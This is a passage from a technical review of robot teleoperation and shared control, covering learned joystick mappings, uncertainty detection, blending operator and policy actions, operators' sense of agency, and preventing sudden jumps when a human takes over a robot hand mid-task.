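$$\|q_2 - q_0\| = \|(H(q_0) - H(q_1))\,u\| \le L\,\|q_1 - q_0\|\,\|u\|$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the matrix can change with the joint angles. Przystupa and colleagues train the network so that $L$ is at most 1. If the operator pushes the stick halfway, $\|u\| = 0.5$, and the opposite push undoes at least half of the step. They call this soft reversibility.

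They also adjust the matrix so that its two columns are at right angles. Otherwise, both axes of the stick could produce almost the same movement. The proof doesn't cover this adjustment, but tests on a real robot arm suggest that soft reversibility still holds with it.

In the bottle task, people succeeded significantly more often with the state-conditioned map than with the alternatives. Many failures with the autoencoder happened after someone steered the arm into a position the demonstrations had not covered. From there, every direction of the stick sometimes seemed to move the gripper away from the bottle.

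Another 14 people had two minutes to pick up a cup of beans, pour the beans into a bowl and put the cup back. People did significantly better with the state-conditioned map or ordinary modes than with the autoencoder. Success rates with the map and with modes did not differ significantly, even though people using modes switched about 18 times on average and the map required no switching.

The autoencoder's poor results conflict with those of Losey and colleagues. Przystupa and colleagues suggest that earlier systems may have included extra rules to hide the autoencoder's faults, such as stopping the arm whenever the stick was near its centre.

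Przystupa, Gidel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Nonlinear Action Maps in Data-Driven Teleoperation*, then asked whether a mapping has to be linear or only odd, meaning that reversing the input reverses the output. They built two nonlinear mappings. One was an autoencoder penalized during training for asymmetry or movement at zero input. The other was a network that was exactly odd because it had no bias terms and used only odd activation functions.

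They expected little benefit, because any smooth odd function is close to a straight line near zero. For example, the hyperbolic tangent, which their networks used, turns 0.3 into 0.291. Their learned mappings were also nearly linear over the range of inputs people used.

Fifteen people then used the two nonlinear mappings, the state-conditioned linear map and ordinary modes to pick up a cup, empty it and throw it away. NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly among the four. A study this small could miss a modest difference, and everyone used the modes first, so they had more practice by the time they tried the learned mappings. The data seemed to matter more than the type of network. The modified autoencoder needed three sets of demonstrations to learn a useful mapping, while the other two could usually learn one from any single set.

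Oddness does have a theoretical advantage for longer movements. In continuous time, an operator can return the arm exactly to where it started by replaying a series of inputs in reverse order, with each one negated. A real controller works in steps, which causes some error, but Przystupa and colleagues proved a bound on this error that shrinks as the controller updates faster.

### Detecting when the mapping is unsure

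A decoder outputs seven precise numbers even when its estimate of what the operator wants is unreliable. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to detect when this happens. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction that contains the right answer a chosen proportion of the time, here 90%.

1. The network predicts the seven joint velocities and a lower and upper limit for each.
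2. The target user supplies some examples for which the intended action is known. For each one, the software calculates how much it must stretch the ranges to include all seven intended velocities.
3. It stretches the ranges for new inputs by a factor that would have been enough for about 90% of the examples so far.
4. After each new example, it adjusts the permitted error rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t)$$

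Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the ranges missed the intended action and 0 if they contained it. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, as a 90% target requires.

5. The software combines the widths of the seven ranges into one score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

In one test, half of the demonstrations showed a cup being picked up by its handle and half by its lip. The network's original ranges contained the intended action only 52.7% of the time, and calibration raised this to 92.6%. In another test, a researcher imitated a user who took very indirect routes to a target, and calibration raised the figure from 68.8% to 90.2%. The original ranges did worst with real people who expected the joystick's directions to work differently than in the training data. They contained the intended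 action less than 10% of the time, and calibration raised this to just under 90%.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. With these settings, Zhao and colleagues' formula allows the average miss rate over $T$ steps to differ from 10% by up to $181/T$. This limit falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at 20 steps a second. The adjustment also requires knowing, after each step, what the user intended. Recorded demonstrations supply this information, but during live control only the user has it, and asking takes up their time.

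Flagged inputs had larger errors on average. For example, when all the demonstrations grasped the cup by its handle, the average prediction error was 0.018 for flagged inputs and 0.010 for the rest. But uncertainty was lowest at the handle, and most of those flags came during the approach through open space, where the demonstrations were imprecise because precision hardly mattered.

The score also can't distinguish a sloppy demonstration from a real choice between the handle and the lip. Asking the operator would help if there is a real choice, but would be a nuisance if the demonstration was only sloppy. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the flags to stop the robot or ask for clarification, but they did not test either use with an operator.

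### Errors that nobody demonstrated

A flag can warn the operator that the mapping is unreliable, but it can't add a movement that the mapping lacks. Suppose the demonstrations cover reaching, stabbing and cutting, and the fork gets caught under the rim of the plate. Freeing it may require a small roll and a backward pull that nobody demonstrated. If the required change points in a random direction in the seven-dimensional action space, the closest action that two controls can produce will typically point about 58° away. The controls' effects change as the arm moves, so a roundabout series of inputs might still free the fork. But controllability covers only states in the demonstrations, which don't include the caught fork.

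This limitation is worse for correcting a policy than for ordinary teleoperation, because policies often fail in situations missing from their training data. If designers train the decoder on the same demonstrations as the policy, the operator's controls will probably become unreliable in those situations too.

Operators can also move outside the training data by accident. In the cup study, Przystupa and colleagues told people how the movements had been generated and showed them videos of the movements, but people still tended to head straight for the container when a less direct route would have been more likely to succeed.

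A learned mapping can remove a correction that was available earlier. Losey and colleagues simulated people who started towards one coffee cup and then changed their minds. The decoder's output depended on both the person's input and the robot's estimate of which cup the person wanted. Once the robot had high confidence in the first cup, no input moved the arm towards the second. Training the decoder to keep every goal reachable solved this problem, but only for goals the designers had listed in advance.

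More varied training data might help, and a robot can generate it without human demonstrations. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (Mehta, Parekh and Losey, 2021), a simulated arm practised by itself and was rewarded for staying close to objects and for putting them into states unlike the recent ones. An encoder and decoder then compressed what it had learned into controls that ten people used to clear clutter, pour from a container and throw the container away. They finished sooner than with ordinary modes.

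However, participants' survey answers were inconclusive. The robot had learned to push objects off the table, which earned a high reward because it greatly changed the objects' state. Mehta and colleagues believe that such unexpected movements confused people. More variety gives the operator more possible corrections but also adds movements the operator would not want to trigger by mistake.

Tao and colleagues, who developed the language-model method for choosing joystick mappings, object that latent actions usually need many expert demonstrations and are hard to adapt to new tasks. Losey and colleagues needed only 20 minutes of demonstrations, but these covered just a few eating tasks at one table.

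Good hand-designed controls are also a stronger baseline than the ordinary modes used in most of these studies. Wang and colleagues found that a learned state-conditioned linear map was 50 seconds slower on average than Point and Go. Przystupa worked on both systems, so careless implementation is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Point and Go gave people more controls, with a third joystick axis and a second mode.

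Losey and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary control modes alongside the learned controls. For an unfamiliar task, the user returns to the ordinary modes, and the software adds the recorded movements to the training data. They have not worked out how to tell when there is enough new data, or how to stop new latent actions from disrupting old ones. An operator correcting a policy would also need to recognise quickly that the learned controls can't produce the right movement, and then remember how the ordinary modes work.

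## Combining the operator's input with the agent's own action

Modes and learned mappings translate the operator's input into movement, but the operator still has to steer the robot all the way to the goal. Shared control can make up for a weak or noisy input, because the software contributes an action of its own. But the robot will then sometimes do something the operator didn't ask for, which is a problem if the operator stepped in because the software was wrong.

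### Supervisory control and virtual fixtures

William Ferrell showed in 1965 that people who control a remote arm over a delayed connection tend to make a small movement and then wait to see its result. He and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the operator gives a high-level command, such as "pick up the sample", and the robot works out the movements. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer makes all the decisions, including whether to inform the person.

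Supervisory control removes the person from the moment-to-moment work, so it doesn't help with tasks that need a person's hands. For these tasks, *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992) proposed virtual fixtures, which are simulated surfaces that the operator can feel through the control device, or sounds that signal position. They help the operator do a remote task more accurately, faster and with less attention, as a ruler does for someone drawing a straight line.

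In Rosenberg's experiment, eight people wore an exoskeleton that controlled a robot arm and could push back against their movements. They moved a peg from one hole to another. The most effective fixture, which combined simulated surfaces with a tone, cut the average time from 1.54 to 0.92 seconds. Performance, measured in bits per second using Fitts' law, rose by 70%. Some of this gain may come from practice. Rosenberg tracked learning from day to day to correct for it, but in a later session six people averaged 1.27 seconds with no fixture.

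The simplest fixture was a flat surface that kept the operator's hand in one plane. The robot could already move only in that plane, but the average time still fell from 1.62 to 1.34 seconds. Even after 144 practice trials, people had apparently been putting effort into hand movement that didn't affect the robot.

In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (1993), Rosenberg measured how delay affected six people's performance. Without fixtures, performance fell by 36% with a delay of 250 milliseconds and by 44% with 450 milliseconds. With the best fixtures, performance did not measurably fall, because the operator's own equipment generates the fixtures' surfaces, which respond immediately.

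*Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* distinguishes fixtures that guide the operator along a path from those that keep the robot out of forbidden regions. Both kinds work even when the system doesn't know exactly what the operator wants. But Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, note that fixtures generally rely on an input device with many degrees of freedom, which limits their use for someone with a joystick.

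### Inferring the goal, then blending

To supply the movement that a joystick user can't specify, software has to guess the user's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call their general method policy blending. The robot infers what the operator is reaching for, computes its own action $a_r$ towards that goal, and combines it with the operator's action $a_h$ using the weighted average from the first section, $(1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$.

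To infer the goal, they assume that people move fairly efficiently. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to some object, that object is probably not the goal. In the simplest version of their formula,

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\text{detour}(G)}$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability of goal $G$ before the operator moves. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. Suppose a cup and a bottle are equally likely goals, and every 10 cm of movement costs one unit. The gripper has moved 20 cm.

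| | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Distance still to go | 31 cm | 45 cm |
| Detour | 1 cm | 15 cm |
| $e^{-\text{detour}}$ | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Probability | 80% | 20% |

If the gripper moves another 10 cm straight towards the cup and is then 42 cm from the bottle, the detour for the bottle grows to 22 cm and the cup's probability rises to 89%. Prior knowledge that the operator reaches for the bottle three times as often as the cup would lower the cup's probability after the first 20 cm to 57%.

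The robot then has to decide how much to help. Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid assistance, in which $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence but never reaches 1, with aggressive assistance, in which the robot takes over completely once its confidence passes a threshold. Eight students tried to grasp one of two objects with a robot arm, which they controlled by moving their own arms in front of a camera. In half of the tasks, the researchers gave the robot the right goal. In the other half, the robot assumed that the nearer object was the goal, which was wrong until the person had moved most of the way to the other one.

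The robot's wrong guesses added an average of 30 seconds to a task, and timid assistance worked better in those cases. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with aggressive assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had eight participants, but it is a low error rate for a robot working in a cluttered kitchen.

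People also steered less precisely when the robot assisted aggressively, so their movements gave the robot less evidence for inferring their goal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that $\alpha$ should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

### When the average is worse than either action

Suppose a robot is driving towards a vase. The operator steers left (+1) to go round it, and the agent steers right (−1). Either would work, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the blend is

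$$0.5 \times (+1) + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

and the robot drives straight into the vase. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the result is +0.2, which may still be too little to miss it. Javdani and colleagues identify this as a basic defect of blending, because the software combines two decisions without evaluating the action that results.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that an operator can always free a stuck robot under blended control, unless the robot's action opposes every input the operator tries and $\alpha$ has exactly the value that cancels that input. The proof doesn't show that the resulting movement is safe.

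Blending has another problem when the operator controls only a few of many numbers. If a joystick supplies two of the 54 numbers for a two-handed robot and the software fills in zeros for the rest, $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the speed of 52 joints that the operator didn't mean to affect. A separate $\alpha$ for each dimension would avoid this, with $\alpha = 1$ wherever the operator has given no input. But the fingers would then keep following the policy while the operator changed the wrist's motion, and the finger and wrist motions might no longer be compatible.

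### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending usually starts only when the robot is confident about the goal. Javdani and colleagues found that reaching that confidence can take most of the task. When people used a robot arm to pick up a bite of food, a blending method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach it and assisted for only 31% of the time.

Their alternative chooses an action that is useful for several goals at once. For each possible goal $g$, the software estimates the cost $Q_g(s,a_h,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then finishing the task, given the operator's input. It then chooses

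$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s, a_h, a)$$

This approximation, called hindsight optimization, assumes the robot will know the operator's goal after the next step. The robot can then solve for each goal separately and average the costs. The exact problem would require planning for everything the robot might later learn about the goal, which is too much to compute. Because of the assumption, the robot never opposes the operator just to find out what they want.

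Because the method averages costs instead of actions, it can also avoid the vase. Suppose passing on the side the operator doesn't want has a cost of 4, hitting the vase has a cost of 100, and there is a 60% chance the operator wants to go left. The robot then goes left, because that has an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 2.4 for going right and 100 for going straight.

When a plate held several bites, the robot could turn the fork and bring it close to all of them before it was clear which one the person wanted. Participants said this early help was the most useful, because that part of the task took the longest. With the new method, they reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with blending, both in feeding and in a simpler grasping task. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no significant preference between the two in the grasping task.

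The method assumes that the operator's goal is fixed and that the assistance doesn't change how the operator behaves. It also needs a cost estimate for every goal. If the operator has a goal without such an estimate, such as moving the plate, the robot will keep helping with the food.

### Assistance without a list of goals

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assistant that works without the list. It observes the situation and the operator's input, and learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. It then ranks the actions by how similar they are to the operator's and takes the most similar one that isn't much worse than the best, as Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. If the best action has a value of 100 and the designer tolerates a loss of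 20%, the assistant leaves an operator's action worth 85 unchanged. It replaces an action worth 60 with the most similar one worth at least 80.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and with four people flying a real quadrotor. The assistance helped both groups. But the designer has to choose the tolerance and define what makes two actions similar, which is much harder for a hand with 20 joints than for a lander with a few engine settings.

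Tan and colleagues limited the interventions directly, either with a fixed budget for each attempt or with a penalty for each intervention. They used simulated operators, so their results don't show whether people would prefer a budget. A budget could also run out just before the operator makes a serious mistake.

Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, instead trained a diffusion model on expert actions, with all information about the goal removed. The correction works as follows:

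1. The software adds random noise to the operator's action.
2. The model removes the noise in steps, and each step brings the action closer to what an expert might do in that situation.
3. A setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixes how much noise to add. At 0 the operator's action goes through unchanged. At 1 almost nothing of it survives, and the model produces an expert action of its own choosing.

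If experts always go round the vase, the corrected action should also go left or right of it. But with too much noise, the action may not take the side the operator chose. *FlashBack* (2025) warns that diffusion models used this way are prone to ignoring the user's input, and proposes a faster model that stays closer to the nearest expert action.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistant that adds a learned correction to the operator's command. The assistant was trained by reinforcement learning to help a simulated operator. In a user study with three fine assembly tasks, people succeeded more often, worked faster and rated the experience better with the assistant than with direct teleoperation. Direct teleoperation often failed because of slight misalignments that people could hardly see and found even harder to fix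 through the interface. Assistance suits these tasks because the correction serves the operator's own goal and changes the motion by only a few millimetres.

### Intervening only when every goal benefits

All these methods can alter the operator's action at any time. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, let the operator's action through unless the assistant's is better whatever the goal. IDA stands for interventional diffusion assistance, and its assistant is Yoneda and colleagues' diffusion model. At each step the software computes

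$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{sign}\big(Q(s,a_r \mid g) - Q(s,a_h \mid g)\big)$$

where $Q$ is now the expected reward of an action, so higher is better, and $|G|$ is the number of possible goals. Each goal counts +1 if the assistant's action is better for it and −1 if the operator's is. The assistant intervenes only if $A = 1$. With nine landing sites, if its action is better for eight and worse for one, then $A = 7/9$ and the operator keeps control.

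Eight people played Lunar Lander alone, with constant diffusion correction ($\gamma = 0.2$) and with IDA. Nobody told them which version they were using.

| Outcome | Alone | Constant correction | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed or flew off the screen | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

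Constant correction prevented the most crashes, but it stopped people from landing in about one attempt in seven. Participants found IDA easier than constant correction and felt more in control with it. They felt their inputs mattered about as much as when they played alone.

McMahan and colleagues prove that, with IDA, a nearly perfect operator does no worse than they would alone, and a very poor one does no worse than the assistant would alone. Both guarantees depend on accurate value estimates, which came from an expert trained for up to three million steps in simulation. The game has only two controls, and accurately estimating the value of every possible action would be much harder for a hand with many joints.

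### Learning to read an input from success and failure

IDA needs an operator's action to judge, and so does blending. Some people have no way to give one. A person who can move only their eyes can look at a light switch, but a webcam image of a gaze isn't a command for seven joints. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ASHA*, train software to interpret such inputs while the person uses it:

1. The robot first practises many tasks by itself in simulation, such as pressing different switches. It learns a policy that performs each one when given three numbers, a latent action that stands for a whole behaviour instead of a single movement.
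2. The user watches a few videos of the robot at work while a webcam records their gaze. This gives a first rough mapping from 128 gaze measurements to the three numbers.
3. The user looks wherever seems natural, the robot acts, and the user presses a button to report success or failure.
4. After a success, the software knows which switch the user wanted. It works out what the robot should have done at every moment, including during earlier failed attempts at the same task, and trains the mapping to produce those actions.

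Each button press conveys one bit, but a single success lets the software label every moment of several attempts. With simulated users, ASHA pressed the right switch 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a mapping that stayed fixed after the videos. When ASHA ignored failed attempts, it did so 54% of the time.

In a test of ASHA, twelve people controlled a simulated arm by gaze. Across 50 attempts, which took about 11 minutes, most succeeded more often with ASHA than with the fixed mapping, and they felt more in control. Some looked straight at the target, while others exaggerated their gaze to correct the robot or looked at distant parts of the screen. The method assumes that people retry the same task until they succeed, and that the designers can specify suitable practice tasks. Like other learned mappings, it wouldn't help with a correction outside what the robot has practised.

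### Who should have the last word

People don't always want more assistance, even when it improves results. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to guide a seven-joint arm to an object with a joystick. The researchers set the assistance level $\alpha$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which. As $\alpha$ rose, the gripper took shorter paths, but participants had a weaker sense of causing its movements. In some trials at high $\alpha$, the path was nearly ideal and participants still had a neutral or better sense of control.

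When participants could set $\alpha$ with a dial, it averaged about 0.5 in 54% of trials and about 1 in 20%. They chose fully manual control in only 5%. However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of the trials it stayed at one setting. The results are therefore weak evidence that people want exactly half the control, but they suggest that few wanted no help.

People with disabilities may have stronger reasons to keep control. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took much less effort than manual control but left users less satisfied. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a project in which people with and without such injuries used spoken instructions to adjust how the robot shared control. According to Collier and colleagues, participants in this line of work chose settings that performed worse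 than the optimal one, even after trying it.

The results for IDA and ASHA suggest that assistance doesn't have to reduce an operator's sense of control. An operator who keeps crashing without assistance may not feel in control either. But operators can also feel in control when they aren't. Some participants in Dragan and Srinivasa's study followed the robot's movements without realising that it had taken over. If the robot had been heading for the wrong object, they might have been slow to notice.

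*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should sometimes guide people towards a more effective strategy than the one they prefer, while keeping their trust. This is reasonable if the robot knows the better way to carry a table through a door, but much harder to defend when the operator's job is to catch the robot's mistakes. Like a learned mapping, an assistant trained on the same data as the policy is likely to fail where the policy does, and it would then override the operator when the correction matters most.

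Combining the two inputs can prevent the operator from stopping the agent. If the operator lets go of the stick to stop an arm moving at 10 cm a second, and $\alpha = 0.8$, the arm continues at 8 cm a second. IDA could override a pilot who wants to abort a landing, because its list of goals contains only places to land. A stop command therefore has to bypass the blend. Collier and colleagues' robot came close to this by blending only the direction of movement. The joystick alone set the speed, so the arm stood still whenever the operator let go, even at $\alpha = 1$.

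Software can also treat sustained disagreement as a signal to give up control. When Dragan and Srinivasa's robot aggressively headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence until it followed them. Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the operator's command and the robot's motion, which software can compute at every step. If the operator pushes left and the arm moves forward, the angle is 90°. They suggest using this angle to monitor the operator's sense of control, but the software could also set $\alpha$ to zero when a large angle persists and let the operator take over.

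## Taking control in the middle of an action

When control passes from software to the operator, the operator's commands replace the policy's from one step to the next. Suppose a robot hand is gripping a drill, and the operator, whose own hand is relaxed, sees it heading for the wrong screw. The operator presses a pedal to take over with a sensor glove. Because the glove senses an open hand, the robot's fingers open and drop the drill.

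### The takeover jump

A takeover jump is a sudden change of command when control passes from the policy to an operator whose pose does not match the robot's. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, measure its size as

$$J = \|q(t_0^+) - q(t_0^-)\|$$

where $q$ lists the hand's joint commands, and $t_0^-$ and $t_0^+$ are the steps just before and just after the takeover.

Limiting the speed of the joints does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues use a robot whose actions consist of 54 numbers, and the command for a joint can change by at most 10° per step. At 30 steps a second, a finger can still open by 60° in a fifth of a second.

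The problem gets worse with more finger joints. With a simple gripper, the operator has to match only one number, how far the gripper is open. If an operator had an independent 95% chance of matching each joint closely enough, the chance of matching all 20 joints of a hand would be 36%, and the chance of matching all 40 joints of two hands would be 13%. The real odds are better because fingers move together, but one badly placed finger can be enough to lose a grip.

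A jump can also do damage even if the robot doesn't drop anything. In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests, the jumps were smaller when the robot held a drill than when it held a bread clip, because the hand is closed around the drill and more open around the clip. But the smaller jumps still made the robot release the drill's trigger.

Matching the robot's pose is not always enough, either. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) points out that a robot pressing on something also exerts a force. If the operator doesn't reproduce that force immediately when taking over, the contact changes abruptly.

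Jumps also contaminate the training data. Zhu and colleagues note that the first movements after a takeover may show the operator aligning their hand with the robot's rather than recovering from the policy's mistake. At 30 steps per second, one second of alignment produces 30 examples that teach the policy to rearrange the robot's fingers just when its grip is at risk.

The moments just after a correction begins are also some of the most valuable to learn from, because they show when the policy needed correcting and in which direction. Xu, Hou and colleagues got their best results when training drew more often on those moments.

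### Leader arms that follow the robot

One way to prevent a jump is to keep the operator's device in the same pose as the robot. An ordinary leader arm stays wherever the operator left it while the policy moves the robot. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HACTS*, compare this to a self-driving car whose steering wheel doesn't turn with its wheels, so that a driver who grabs it may lose control. Their leader arm has motors and works in both directions:

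1. When a person demonstrates a task, the leader's joint angles drive the robot.
2. When the policy is in control, the software sends the robot's joint angles to the leader's motors, and the leader copies the robot.
3. When the operator presses a foot pedal, the leader drives the robot again. The two are already in the same pose, so the first command changes almost nothing.

The method needs only joint positions, which most robot arms report. The parts for one leader arm cost $247.

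Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, use a similar arrangement for a two-armed mobile robot with 20 degrees of freedom. The leader's motors produce a torque

$$\tau_L = \alpha K_p(\theta_F - \theta_L) + \beta K_d(\dot\theta_F - \dot\theta_L)$$

where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_F$ are the joint angles of the leader and the follower, and a dot marks their speeds. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the leader towards the robot's pose, and the second damps the motion. While the policy is in control, the spring is stiff, which keeps the two close together. During teleoperation it is softer, so the operator can move the leader easily and still feel a scaled-down version of the forces on the robot.

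The operator must also be able to take over quickly. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) uses touch sensors in the leader's grips, so the operator takes control by touching a grip, without pressing a separate button. The software uses different thresholds for touch and release and waits briefly before returning control, so a momentary loss of contact doesn't end the takeover.

On Ai and colleagues' two-armed robot, a takeover gives the operator control of the arms, torso, wheels and grippers together, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator corrects an arm. Operators used the whole robot during corrections, and base movements made up about a third of the body-part activity that the researchers counted.

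All three systems produced useful training data. On Ai and colleagues' eight tasks, average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with 100 extra demonstrations and to 93.9% with 100 episodes of corrections. In Wu and colleagues' kitchen task, policies trained on 45 episodes that included corrections completed all four steps in 30% of trials, while policies trained on 45 episodes of demonstrations alone never did. The operator controlled the robot for only 52% of the steps in the data with corrections.

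The results for HACTS are less clear. On three tasks, policies trained partly on corrections succeeded more often than policies trained on the same number of episodes with demonstrations alone (80% against 60%, 90% against 80%, and 70% against 60%). But each figure comes from ten trials, so the differences are only one or two successes. When the researchers moved the objects to new positions, corrections raised success from zero to between 30% and 50%. However, only the corrections included the new positions, which gave the policies trained on them an advantage.

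These experiments compare corrections with demonstrations. They don't compare leader arms that follow the robot with ones that stay still, so they don't show how much the motors contributed. The design makes it clear that matching poses removes the jump, but not how much this improves the resulting policy.

The approach is also hard to extend to fingers. An ordinary sensor glove has no motors, so it can't bend the operator's fingers to match the robot's. A motorised exoskeleton could, but Wu and colleagues warn that making one follow a policy could be unsafe for the wearer.

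### Transferring only the movement since takeover

If the operator's hand can't follow the robot's, the software can ignore the difference between them. As with the clutch on a VR controller, it transfers only the operator's movement since takeover. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a simple version for a robot hand:

$$q_t = q^{\text{robot}}_{t_0} + \big(R(g_t) - R(g_{t_0})\big)$$

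Here $g_t$ is the glove's reading at time $t$, and $R$ converts it into joint angles for the robot. Suppose one joint of the robot's index finger is bent to 50° around the drill, while the operator's corresponding joint is at 10°. At takeover, the bracketed term is zero, so the robot's joint stays at 50°. If the operator then bends that joint to 15°, the robot's joint moves to 55°.

The 40° difference remains, though, so if the operator straightens their finger completely, the robot's joint opens only to 40°. To open it further, the operator has to disconnect, bend their own finger and connect again. Several such differences at once can also spoil a pinch, because the operator's thumb and finger may touch while the robot's do not.

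HandITL, the method in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, deals with this by tracking the operator's fingertips instead of copying changes in each joint. At each step, the software searches for robot joint angles that satisfy four aims as well as possible:

- The vectors from the robot's wrist to its fingertips should change by the same amount as the operator's have since takeover, after scaling for hand size.
- When the operator's thumb and finger come close together, the robot's should close into a pinch as well. This aim gains weight as the operator's fingers approach each other.
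- Parts of the robot's hand should keep a safe distance from one another.
- The joints should not move far in a single step.

For the arms, HandITL adds a residual correction, a small adjustment to the policy's command that does not replace it. The software measures how fast the operator's wrist is moving, smooths the result and adds it to the policy's target position:

$$p_t = p^{\pi}_t + g\,\dot p^{\,h}_t\,\Delta t$$

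Here $p^{\pi}_t$ is the policy's target, $\dot p^{\,h}_t$ is the wrist's velocity, $g$ sets how strongly that velocity counts, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. A similar formula handles rotation. When the operator's hand stops, the adjustment fades to zero, so the operator doesn't have to find a neutral position, as they would with rate control on a free-moving device. But if the policy's target is still the wrong screw by then, the policy can steer the arm back there. For larger mistakes, HandITL has a full-takeover mode, in which the operator's commands dominate.

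### What the HandITL tests found

Li, Huang and colleagues tested HandITL on a robot with two arms of 7 degrees of freedom each and two hands of 21 each, for a total of 56. Two operators wore gloves with VR controllers attached and used foot pedals to intervene.

In the first test, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while an operator took over three times in each of ten trials. With the clip, the average jump was 0.0438 when control switched directly to the glove, 0.00623 with a method that simply added the changes in the joint commands, and 0.000068 with HandITL, which was 99.8% lower than with direct switching. With the drill, HandITL cut the jump by 99.0%, from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Direct switching often caused the robot to drop the tool or release the trigger, while the grip held in nearly every trial with HandITL.

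The second test measured how well operators could work after taking over. They started in control, so there was no jump. They picked up and placed small parts, then picked up a drill and pressed its trigger. Each operator did each task five times with each method.

| Measure | HandITL | Direct teleoperation | Adding joint changes | Step-by-step fingertip mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, parts | 42.8 s | 52.9 s | 56.7 s | 68.0 s |
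| Retries in 10 trials, parts | 1 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Average time, drill | 14.4 s | 15.5 s | 17.3 s | 19.4 s |
| Pressed the drill's trigger | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Operators retried once with HandITL and eight times with direct teleoperation, a large difference for ten trials. The time saved is less certain because most of the average gain on the parts task came from one operator. The first operator was 3.9 seconds faster with HandITL, and the second was 16.3 seconds faster.

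Direct teleoperation did better than HandITL on the drill's trigger. HandITL's two failures in ten trials could be chance, but a plausible cause is how it maps the operator's fingers to the robot's. In direct teleoperation, the operator's finger position corresponds to the robot's. HandITL's mapping is slightly different, and the operators, who couldn't feel where the trigger was, sometimes needed a moment to adapt. That delay could matter a lot in a correction that lasts a few seconds, though it matters little when someone is collecting demonstrations.

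### Rolling back, aligning and blending

Zhu and colleagues considered relative control but decided to keep absolute commands. Their demonstrations record absolute finger positions, and they wanted corrections to mean the same thing, so that the policy could learn from both. To prevent a jump, they get the operator's hand into the right pose before the takeover:

1. The software keeps a record of the robot's last five seconds. When the operator sees a failure coming, they choose a moment from this record, and the robot returns to the pose it had then.
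2. A display shows the operator's pose next to the robot's, and the operator adjusts their hand until the two are close.
3. The operator takes over, which starts the two-second blend described in the first section.
4. The operator completes the task.

The command in step 3 is

$$q_t = (1-\alpha_s)\,q^{\text{hold}} + \alpha_s\,q^{\text{teleop}}_t, \qquad \alpha_s = \min(s/2,\,1)$$

where $s$ is the number of seconds since takeover, $q^{\text{hold}}$ is the last command before it, and $q^{\text{teleop}}_t$ is the operator's current command. This is the weighted average used in policy blending, except that the policy's side is frozen and the operator always ends up with full control. If one of the operator's joints is still 15° off after the alignment, the blend spreads that difference over 60 steps of 0.25° each.

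Alignment protects the training data as well as the grip. If an operator skipped step 2 and took over with an open hand, the blend would prevent a sudden jump, but the operator's recorded commands would still teach the policy to open its hand.

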